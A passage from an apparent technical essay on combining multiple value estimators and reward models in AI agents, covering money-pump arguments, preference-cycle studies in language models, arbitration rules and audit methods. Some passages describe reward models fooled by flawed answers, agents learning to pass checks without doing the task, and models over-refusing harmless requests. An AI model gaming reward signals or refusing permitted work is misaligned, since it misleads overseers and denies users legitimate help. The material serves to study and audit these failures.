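Petersen compares the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare hay with water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, anyone can predict where it will end up, but it never preferred hay to water. He also proves limits on how far unexpected new options can settle an agent's preferences.

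Petersen is right that an agent with memory, foresight and no preference cycles can avoid exploitation by money pumps without complete preferences. Wentworth's objection is about whether people can redirect the agent after it has picked a plan, and it is a serious one for Thornley's proposal. Even if the agent had no preference between two options at first, anyone who wants it to switch will have to deal with an agent that is already pursuing the other option.

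### The general argument

Writers on AI safety have often used money pumps to predict what capable agents will be like. For agents with several estimators, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Conflict between estimators leads to incoherent choices.
2. Incoherent choices make an agent exploitable.
3. Exploitation is likely in practice.
4. Training, or the agents' own changes to themselves, will therefore make them coherent.

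### Conflict and incoherent choice

An agent's choices are coherent however much its estimators conflict, provided that it maximizes a fixed weighted sum of their values and they all evaluate the same policy with the same discount factor. But designers often avoid fixed sums, either because the estimators have no common scale or because the designers want a goal to count for more in some states than in others. Majority votes, priority rankings that allow small losses on higher goals, and switching between estimators can all produce incoherent choices.

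Something similar may happen in systems that nobody designed as a committee. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven language models to choose between pairs of items, including jokes and potential victims of a runaway car. One model sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. Random noise around a single ranking could not explain the models' inconsistencies, and a mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted their choices better.

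On the car dilemmas, the mixture for one model amounted to about five rankings, while another model needed only one. In 8 of the 28 combinations of model and task, the mixture needed only one ranking, but the tests still found significant inconsistency. Conflicting rankings therefore explain only part of the inconsistency. Chawla and colleagues claim only that the models choose as if they had several rankings, not that they contain separate estimators.

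A better objection is that a change of head may reflect a real change in circumstances. The robot isn't confused if it wants a light pack for an urgent job and a large one for a long job. Suppose the right pack really is worth 2 points on each job, and the robot alternates between the two kinds:

| Policy over two jobs | Benefit | Total at a fee of 1 | Total at a fee of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always keep the large pack | 2 | 2 | 2 |
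| Swap before each job | 4 | 2 | 1 |

Even here, swapping is worthwhile only if the fee is below 1, but each head, when in control, would accept any fee up to 2 because its estimate leaves out the cost of swapping back. If several jobs of one kind come in a row, each swap brings more benefit and can justify a higher fee.

The objection fails if the depot labels a job "urgent" when its deadline hasn't changed. Gustafsson argues that two outcomes count as different only if it is rational to care about the difference. Otherwise, one could justify any series of choices by describing the options in enough detail. So whether the robot is adapting or being exploited depends on whether the label is true.

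### Incoherence and losses

Petersen's proofs show that the second premise holds for cyclic preferences but not for incomplete ones. Remembering rejected options also limits the losses from cycles, but this rule can override the agent's preferences. After the agent that votes by majority pays 1 to exchange A for C, it would have to refuse B, because the majority prefers A to B. It has then paid only 1, for an item that it prefers to A, but it has refused B even though it prefers B to C.

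The same rule would stop the robot from buying back the large pack, because it would end up with a pack it had already given up and be 2 poorer. This protects the robot from a depot that writes false labels. But if the jobs really differ, the robot is left with a light pack on long jobs. Designers could change the rule to count a large pack on an ordinary job as a new option, but the depot could then use false labels again, so the robot needs labels that the depot can't change.

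A coherent agent can still be exploited. An agent that maximises a fixed weighted sum of its estimators' values can lose to anyone who finds an error that all the estimators share. With variance voting, someone can change the agent's decision by adding an option that no estimator rates highly, even if the agent's preferences contain no cycle.

### Attempts to exploit learned agents

Gustafsson's book doesn't support the third premise. The book is about whether preferences are rational, so it treats the likelihood of meeting a money pump as irrelevant. A designer does have to consider that likelihood, which is low for a warehouse robot that never trades with strangers.

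One reply is that an agent can lose out even when no trader is exploiting it. If the robot keeps changing packs because its job labels fluctuate, it wastes time and wears out its connectors even if the depot is honest. Another is that language-model agents may buy things or negotiate with strangers, who can choose the wording and order of their offers. If the agent keeps no memory between conversations, it also won't know which offers it has already turned down.

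No one appears to have published an attempt to money-pump a reinforcement-learning agent with several critics or value heads. The closest work is on language models. Andrews (2026) reports in *Revealed Rationality* that Chadwick and colleagues (2025) found that money pumps could directly exploit models' cyclic preferences, and that the models' inconsistent probabilities allowed Dutch books, which are sets of bets that lose money whatever happens.

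Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measured how much a bettor could gain from 15 language models. They asked the models for the probabilities that a share's return the next day would fall within various ranges, usually asking each question in a separate session. In one especially inconsistent case, a model gave two neighbouring ranges probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833, but gave the combined range 0.8167. At prices set by those probabilities, a bettor could guarantee a profit by betting on each range separately and against the combined range, because the two separate bets together cost less than the combined one.

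The guaranteed profit averaged 0.2 per cent of the amount staked for the most consistent model and 19.9 per cent for the least consistent. Adding irrelevant details to the question could increase this profit tenfold. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) points out that even a low rate may matter, since a bettor can raise the stakes. But Andrews and Sarkar calculated the profits without placing bets, and they tested the models' beliefs rather than their values.

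The order of the options can also affect an agent's choice. In *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), Llama 4's choices between moral violations at one level of severity fitted a single ranking of moral principles, but not when the researchers presented the same pairs in reverse order. A trader who controls the order could try to exploit such differences.

Researchers can also use past choices to estimate possible losses, without involving a trader. *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (2026) gives an example in which a consumer buys one basket of goods for 11 and later, at different prices, another for 9. The second basket would have cost 8 at the first prices, and the first would have cost 7 at the second prices. Someone who bought each basket at its lower price and sold it to the consumer at its higher price would make 5 on sales of 20.

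*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that models seldom made cyclic choices between investment portfolios when they had to answer with a single token, so a trader would find few cycles to exploit in such settings. So the third premise is plausible for language models that deal with strangers, particularly for less consistent models, but there is no direct evidence for it in agents with several learned critics.

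### Pressure towards coherence

Even if exploitation is common, it may not make an agent coherent in general. Training corrects the losses that occur during training, and there are simpler ways to prevent them than making all the agent's preferences consistent. The robot's designers could limit how often it changes packs, or make each head's values include what the robot gives up to swap back. An agent could then be safe from one trader but still be inconsistent everywhere else.

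Defenders of the argument can point to evidence that more capable models are more coherent. *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (Lucassen, Henry and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which two language models chose between cards from the game Dominion. GPT-4 had far fewer preference cycles than the older GPT-3.5. When the researchers showed GPT-4 a cycle in its own preferences and asked whether to keep or remove it, the model always chose to remove it. But the models only stated what they would do, and nobody checked whether their later choices changed.

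*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) compared 20 models and found that cycles became rarer as capability rose, with a correlation of −0.67 on a set of Quora questions. Part of this trend came from weaker models that favour an option because of its position. Without the most biased models, the correlation was −0.60 on the Quora questions and only −0.25 on professional tasks, where it could easily be due to chance. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) found that larger and more advanced models give more human-like answers on tasks about preferences. These answers aren't necessarily more coherent, since many of the tasks come from research on human biases.

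Developers can also train for coherence directly. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) trains a language model against an adversary that searches for Dutch books. This makes the conclusion more plausible for probabilities, where the axioms require that the probabilities of an event happening and not happening add up to one. Removing inconsistency from an agent's values doesn't determine what the agent should want.

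The agent that votes by majority can break its cycle by reversing any one of its three pairwise preferences. If it comes to prefer A to C, its ranking becomes A-B-C, the same as estimator 1's. Reversing the preference between A and B gives estimator 2's ranking, and reversing the one between B and C gives estimator 3's. All three changes protect the agent equally well from the trader, but each lets one estimator completely determine the agent's ranking. Adding the values instead would also remove the cycle and would make the agent indifferent between all three items.

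## Choosing an arbitration rule and auditing it

A few facts about an agent eliminate most arbitration rules, so designers can settle those facts in order before choosing a rule. They can then audit the rule by changing its inputs in ways that shouldn't affect the agent's choices and checking whether those choices change.

### Five questions

| Question | Answer | Rule it favours | What the rule gives up |
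|---|---|---|---|
| Do the estimators predict one quantity? | Yes | The mean, or a pessimistic score if the agent can't try out its choices | Protection against overrated actions (mean), or good actions that the data barely cover (pessimism) |
| | No | One of the rules below | |
| Do the goals have a common scale? | Yes | A weighted sum of values for one shared policy | Scale invariance |
| | No | Variance voting, or an arbiter with its own reward | Independence of irrelevant alternatives (variance voting), or non-dictatorship (arbiter) |
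| Do the goals have the same discount factor? | Yes | Fixed weights | Nothing more |
| | No | Weights that the agent updates and remembers | Choices that depend only on the current state |
| Is there a limit that the agent must never trade away? | Yes | A fixed limit, with the other goals weighed within it | Continuity, since no gain can justify even a tiny breach |
| | No | The weighted sum alone | Any guarantee for a single goal |
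| How many candidates will the agent search? | Few | The mean for each goal | Some protection against overrated candidates |
| | Many | A penalty for disagreement, plus outside checks | Good candidates on which the estimators disagree |

The delivery robot's three estimators each predict value for a different goal. Suppose its designers accept a common scale and one discount factor, but require a value of at least 4 for keeping clear of pedestrians. That excludes A, and C has a higher total than B, 14 to 12. If the pedestrian values might be 1 point too high, the designers can raise the minimum to 5, which leaves only C.

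Even estimators of the same quantity may use different units. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, scored the same pairs of better and worse answers with two reward models. Depending on the quality tested, the average score gap between the answers was 4.5 to 9.4 points on one model and 0.02 to 0.10 on the other. A plain average of the two models' scores would nearly always prefer the same answer as the first model. Afrin and Shihab put judges on one scale by shifting and rescaling their scores, using data kept out of the search, the training and the final test. They warn that converting scores to ranks isn't enough to justify adding them.

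Designers often write a limit as a penalty, which is weaker than it looks. For a chat model with separate scores for helpfulness and safety, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests

score = helpfulness − λ × max(0, τ − safety)

with a large λ. If τ is 0.8 and λ is 10, an answer with a safety score of 0.7 loses 1 point, so it still beats a safe answer that is more than 1 point less helpful. A wide search is likely to find such answers if they exist. A real limit would discard them before comparing helpfulness.

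A very large weight on safety has a similar gap. *When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026) trains multimodal (text and image) models to ask clarifying questions about risky requests. Earlier reward schemes included a bonus for short conversations, which discouraged questions where they were needed. The paper's reward gives safety far more weight than anything else. When safety and avoiding needless refusals had similar weights, the model swung between refusing harmless requests and complying with unsafe ones.

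Suppose safety has a weight of 10, and three other terms, each between 0 and 1, have a weight of 1 each. The other terms add up to at most 3, so they can never make up for an answer that is certain to be unsafe. But training maximises the average reward, and a 20 per cent risk of an unsafe answer lowers that average by only 2 points, which the other terms can outweigh.

Searching more candidates requires more accurate estimators. Going from 32 candidates to 1,024 raises Afrin and Shihab's bound on overstatement by 41 per cent, and keeping the bound unchanged would require halving the variance of the panel's error.

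An agent may also use one rule in training and another when it acts. Kwon and colleagues use the highest estimate from four cost critics to restrain the agent's actions. Their training targets use the higher estimate from two critics drawn at random with replacement, so a quarter of the time both draws pick the same critic. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends treating aggregation methods, thresholds and normalisation as part of the reward function, and recording every version of them.

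### Tests on recorded decisions

Designers can run four tests using only a log of every estimator's value for every available action. They can alter the logged values and recompute the choice without running the agent.

| Test | What failure looks like | What a pass does not show |
|---|---|---|
| Rescale one estimator, by factors above and below 1, and add constants to its values | The choice changes although the new scale is as reasonable as the old one | That the goals have sensible weights |
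| Add an option nobody wants, and remove options the agent rejected | The choice among the other options changes | That every other unwanted option is harmless |
| Duplicate one estimator | The choice changes although the copy adds no information | That similar estimators don't count twice |
| Remove one estimator | An estimator that should matter never changes a choice, or one estimator decides nearly everything | That an estimator is unimportant, since another may back it up |

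Applied to the three-action example, these changes affect the three simplest rules very differently:

| Change | Mean | Minimum | Vote by top choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A | B | C |
| Halve estimator 1 | C | B | C |
| Double estimator 1 | A | C | C |
| Duplicate estimator 2 | C | B | C |
| Remove estimator 1 | C | C | C |
| Remove estimator 2 | A | A | A and C tie |
| Remove estimator 3 | A | B | A and C tie |

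Halving estimator 1's values changes the mean's choice from A to C, and even a 15 per cent reduction would be enough. The vote's choice stays the same at every factor. The minimum's choice doesn't change when the values are halved. It switches from B to C only when they grow by more than a third, so a designer who tried only factors below 1 would miss its dependence on scale.

If rescaling an estimator changes the chosen action, that is a failure only if the scale is arbitrary. If the three estimators are critics for the same reward, halving one's output introduces a measurement error, and the mean should change. If designers have a rough exchange rate between goals, they can check whether the choice changes within the range of rates they find plausible.

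Adding an action that every estimator ranks last doesn't affect any of the three rules, but it can change which action variance voting picks, as the doomsday action did. With equal weights and spread measured in this state alone, variance voting picks C from the original actions, but it picks A when a fourth action with values of 2, −20 and −20 is added.

Designers should test the rule with several kinds of unwanted option. Adding an action that comes last in every ranking doesn't affect a rank vote, but adding one that falls between A and C in a single ranking can. Removing a rejected action may change the choice of an agent with slack.

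Duplicating estimator 2 doubles the weight of its goal in the mean relative to the other goals. If the estimators are all critics of the same reward, a copy can also make the mean less accurate. With four independent critics that each have an error variance of 1, adding a copy of one raises the error variance of the mean from 0.25 to 0.28, the same as with about 3.6 independent critics. An exact copy can't change the minimum, but a near-copy, such as the same network trained from another random seed, can lower it, because each one added may give the lowest estimate.

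In the example, removing estimator 1 changes which action is chosen under the mean rule, while removing either estimator 1 or estimator 2 changes which is chosen under the minimum rule. Two similar estimators can both appear irrelevant in this test because each makes up for the loss of the other, so designers should also test removing estimators in pairs.

*Wrong Together* (2026) studied ensembles of language models that simulate users in different countries, and found that an estimate is more likely to be wrong if it changes when one model is removed. The paper scored each warning signal by how often the signal was higher for an invalid estimate than for a valid one, so guessing would score 50%. Instability after removing one model scored 86%, about the same as disagreement between models (87%) and well above uncertainty in the ensemble's combined answer (65%).

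Those scores are for differences between countries, and disagreement was a weaker signal for absolute levels. The models shared 58% of their error variance, and 65% of that shared part was the same in every country, so it cancelled out in comparisons. Choosing an action is also a comparison, so shared errors matter only if they vary between actions. Removing one estimator won't reveal the ones that do.

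### Tests on a running agent

| Test | What failure looks like | What a pass does not show |
|---|---|---|
| Offer a do-nothing action in many different states | The agent keeps choosing it although it could make progress | That the values are right, since the agent may wander between goals instead |
| Offer the options in pairs, then offer exchanges around any cycle for a small fee | The agent pays to get back to where it started | That its choices are consistent in other contexts |
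| Record the agent's plan for each possible event, and compare it with what the agent later does | The agent departs from the plan although the plan covered what happened | That it is consistent over longer periods |
| Raise the number of candidates, and measure their quality from outside | The estimators' scores keep rising while quality stalls or falls | That a larger search is safe, or training against the same estimators |

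Waiting is sometimes right, for example while a pedestrian crosses, but continuing to wait when nothing in the state is changing is a sign of failure. Designers should also compare the estimated value of waiting with the reward the agent then collects. In the earlier two-goal example, the summed value of waiting was 1.8, but the agent collected no reward.

Refusing to answer is a chat model's equivalent of doing nothing, and designers can test for it with harmless requests that look dangerous. *When Reasoning Is Not Enough* includes harmless requests in training and penalises the model for refusing them, because otherwise the model could easily stay safe by refusing everything.

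Ten options give 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. An agent that tossed a coin for every pair would choose cyclically in a quarter of these groups on average, so the tester should repeat each pair in both orders to separate stable cycles from noise. The tester should also vary the context, or the test will miss agents like the robot that alternates between its speed and endurance heads.

The discount factors determine how far ahead the tester needs to look. A one-day test is enough for the work-or-play agent in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, whose factors are 0.5 and 0.9. With factors of 0.95 and 0.99 and the same daily rewards, the agent would prefer to play on each of the next 12 days and to work from the 13th day on, so a tester who looked only ten days ahead would find no reversal.

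To test a larger search, Afrin and Shihab add new candidates to the old ones instead of drawing a fresh set, so any change comes from the extra candidates. The outside measure should then show how good the selected candidates are, which the correlation between a judge's scores and true quality doesn't establish.

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested GPT-5 as a judge on 5,000 prompts with four answers each. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with reference scores across all answers, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Much of the overall agreement came from differences between prompts, because the answers to some prompts were better across the board. This doesn't help a judge choose among the answers to one prompt. Landesberg therefore reports

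recovery = (quality of judge's choice − quality of random choice) / (quality of best choice − quality of random choice)

GPT-5's recovery was 21.0 per cent, and it picked the best answer 31.6 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by chance. Ties were part of the problem, since it gave two answers to the same prompt equal scores in about two-thirds of comparisons. On 7,000 pairs of answers, asking GPT-5 to compare the two directly cut ties from 60 to 4 per cent and raised recovery from 21 to 61 per cent. But 500 of these pairs were easy ones with a deliberately unhelpful answer, and the gain didn't always carry over to choosing among four answers.

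### The estimator that carries a safety concern

For alignment, designers need to know how often the other estimators outvote the one that represents safety, counted as a share of conflicts rather than of all decisions. Suppose the safety estimator conflicts with the others in 100 of 10,000 decisions and loses 90 times. Those losses are only 0.9 per cent of all decisions, but 90 per cent of the decisions in which it could have made a difference.

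The size of each loss also matters. When the delivery robot averages its estimators' scores, it takes an action that scores 0 for keeping clear of pedestrians, even though one that scores 5 is available. People should review a sample of the largest losses, because an overruled safety estimator may have been too cautious.

The safety estimator must also distinguish safe actions from dangerous ones on unfamiliar inputs. To test this, designers should hold out whole categories of input, because a random sample will resemble the training data. *False Floors* (2026) shows how much this matters for routers, which send each request to one of several language models. Benchmarks compare a router with the best single model, and a major benchmark uses the test results to pick that model. The chosen model therefore looks safer than one a developer could have picked in advance. On one set of safety tests,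 the difference in harm was 0.003 to 0.030 points with random samples, but 0.045 to 0.113 with held-out categories. The model that looks safest on familiar categories may therefore be a poor choice for new ones.

*False Floors* also tested an attacker who knew which model they were facing. This lowered GPT-5.4's score for recognising attacks by 19.6 points. The paper recommends judging defences that rely on recognition by how much harm occurs when an attacker chooses the inputs.

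An average can hide a category in which an estimator does worse than chance. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) assembled 1,203 pairs of answers, each with a sound answer and a flawed one designed to fool a reward model. On the pairs held out for testing, eight open reward models preferred the sound answer 68 to 84 per cent of the time. One model averaged 74 per cent but scored 21 per cent, well below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, when the flawed answer left out necessary caveats. The largest model did worse overall than two of the smaller ones.

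### Explaining a choice by its parts

The log can also explain individual decisions. In reward decomposition, a chart shows each action's value as separate bars, one for each part of the reward. To explain why the agent preferred action a to action b, the designer compares them part by part:

difference for part k = Qₖ(s, a) − Qₖ(s, b)

For the robot's choice of A over C, the differences are +7 for speed, −5 for keeping clear of pedestrians and −1 for saving battery, so speed decided the choice. *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-level Robotic Explanations* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) also offers a simpler explanation, which names the part with the largest value. That can be misleading. If every battery value were 100 points higher, saving battery would be the largest part of every action's value, although it counts against A.

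Lu and colleagues gave a language model the values and differences for a robot arm's choices, and the model answered people's questions about them. In their printed example, the arm chose between two blue cubes. The chosen cube had values of 0.557 for colour and 0.516 for shape, and the other had 0.577 and 0.426. The chosen cube was therefore 0.09 better on shape, but the text given to the language model listed the difference as −0.09, which would mean the arm had picked the cube that was worse on both colour and shape. An auditor should recompute such differences from the logged values.

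Researchers have also tested whether people understand the bars. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, 124 people without AI training watched an agent make 14 decisions in a simple strategy game. Some saw reward bars, some saw maps of the features that influenced the values, some saw both and some saw neither. Only the group that saw both described the agent's method significantly better than the group that saw neither.

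Eight participants, all of whom had seen the bars, noticed that the agent overestimated the risk of harming its allies. This error was left over from the random moves in its Sarsa training. The bars made it visible, but most people who saw them missed it. Showing both kinds of explanation also overloaded people. That group hit the time limit 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

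Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, asked people to work out what several agents prioritised. Reward bars significantly improved their answers in both a driving study (127 participants) and a Pac-Man study (159 participants). One driving agent gave speed only slightly more weight than changing lanes. People who saw bars for its most important decisions judged its priorities correctly 55 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent for those who saw videos of the same decisions. The bars made little difference to how confident or satisfied people were.

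Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, added videos of what would have happened if the agent had taken its second-best action. The table shows how often people identified the agents' priorities correctly:

| What participants saw | First study, 115 people | Second study, 49 people |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's behaviour only | 31% | – |
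| Videos of both outcomes | 42% | 40% |
| Reward bars | 45% | 48% |
| Both | 64% | 63% |

The combination worked best in both studies, yet 26 of the 49 people in the second study ranked it last. In the first study, people who saw only the bars or only the videos rated their confidence at about 4 out of 5, although more than half of their answers were wrong. Designers should therefore test what auditors understand instead of asking which explanation they prefer.

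Bars also can't be more accurate than the value estimates they show. Septon and colleagues' agents were subject to the illusion of control, so a bar could include rewards that the agent would never collect. People could still use the bar to infer the agent's priorities, which is what the study measured, but it might not predict what the agent would achieve.

### Inspecting and editing reward heads

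Auditors can also look inside a reward model. Its last step, the reward head, is usually a simple weighted sum

reward = w · h + b

where h is a list of numbers that represents the answer inside the network, w holds the head's weights and b is a constant. Nadaf's software library, reward-lens, splits h into contributions from each part of the network and calculates how many points each one adds to the reward. This is called attribution. The library can also swap one part's activity between a good answer and a bad one and measure how the reward changes, which is called patching.

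Attribution and patching disagreed. Across 64 parts of each reward model, the rank correlation between a part's attribution and its effect when patched averaged −0.26 in one model and −0.03 in the other. In one example, a part in the last layer had the largest attribution, 5.6 points, but patching it had almost no effect. Patching a part in the first layer changed the reward by 30.3 points. Nadaf suggests that other parts of the network can compensate for a change in a late layer, but not for one in an early layer.

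Each comparison used only one pair of answers for each of three qualities, so the exact correlations may not hold more widely. On one processor, attribution took about 10 seconds per pair, while patching all 64 parts took about 30 minutes. At those rates, the study's 695 pairs would take about two hours with attribution and two weeks with patching. Auditors can use attribution to decide where to look, but they need patching to establish what caused a score.

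The library also compares the directions in h that represent different qualities. It classifies two directions as aligned if their cosine similarity is above 0.5 and in conflict if it is below −0.3, and it found no conflicts in either model. But aligned heads can still often rank particular answers differently. If two heads' weights had a cosine similarity of 0.5, and the differences between answers were equally likely to point in any direction, the heads would rank a third of pairs in opposite orders. Auditors should therefore also compare how the heads rank real answers.

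Liu and colleagues edit the head itself. They take pairs in which the reward model preferred the flawed answer and find the average difference in h between the flawed and sound answers. They do this for each kind of flaw and then reduce the head's sensitivity to those directions:

new w = w − α × (the part of w that lies along those directions)

Suppose a head gives 2 points for each unit of correctness and 1 for each unit of polish. A sound answer with 5 units of correctness and 2 of polish scores 12, and a flawed answer with 4 and 5 scores 13. With α = 1, which removes the whole component, the weights become 2.1 and 0.7, and both answers score 11.9. With α = 1.25, the sound answer wins 11.88 to 11.63. This may be why the researchers chose an α above 1 for all eight models.

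Editing raised the models' average rate of preferring the sound answer from 62 to 86 per cent on the kinds of flaw the edits targeted. Further training with the same kind of examples reached 70 per cent, using the better of two versions of each model. These averages come from the paper's results table, but its text gives a slightly smaller gain of 21 points from editing. According to the text, all eight models also improved on the other kinds of flaw, but the table shows small declines in three.

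Editing a reward model to fix one problem can create another. After editing, both of one small model's safety scores on a separate benchmark fell, one from 44.6 to 39.1. Liu and colleagues didn't test the edited reward models in a search or in training, either of which could favor outputs that the models still score wrongly. Designers should therefore repeat the audit after an edit, especially the test with more candidates.

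### Why outside checks are needed and what they cost

Designers need a measure of quality that doesn't come from the estimators, because an audit that uses only their scores can't detect an error they all share. The effort required depends mostly on how easy a decision is to check. A program can check a mathematics answer with almost no human effort. For the 784 legal and policy pairs in Liu and colleagues' benchmark, two qualified lawyers wrote or revised the questions and sound answers, and three law students reviewed every pair.

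The number of decisions to check depends on what designers want to establish. They need about 385 randomly chosen decisions to estimate a failure rate to within 5 percentage points with 95 per cent confidence. They need about 3,000 checked decisions with no failures to show with the same confidence that failures are rarer than one in 1,000. Afrin and Shihab's certificate would have needed about 100,000 pairs of answers.

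Designers should check the actions the agent selects when it chooses among as many candidates as it will have in deployment, including decisions on which the estimators agree. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* recommends also looking for answers with unusually high rewards but weak independent support, and testing whether a trained model improves on measures other than the reward model used to train it.

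A second learned judge is cheaper than a human expert, but it may share the estimators' errors. Designers also need to keep some external checks out of training. If they train the estimators or the agent on every check, the agent can learn to do well on the checks without doing the task well.
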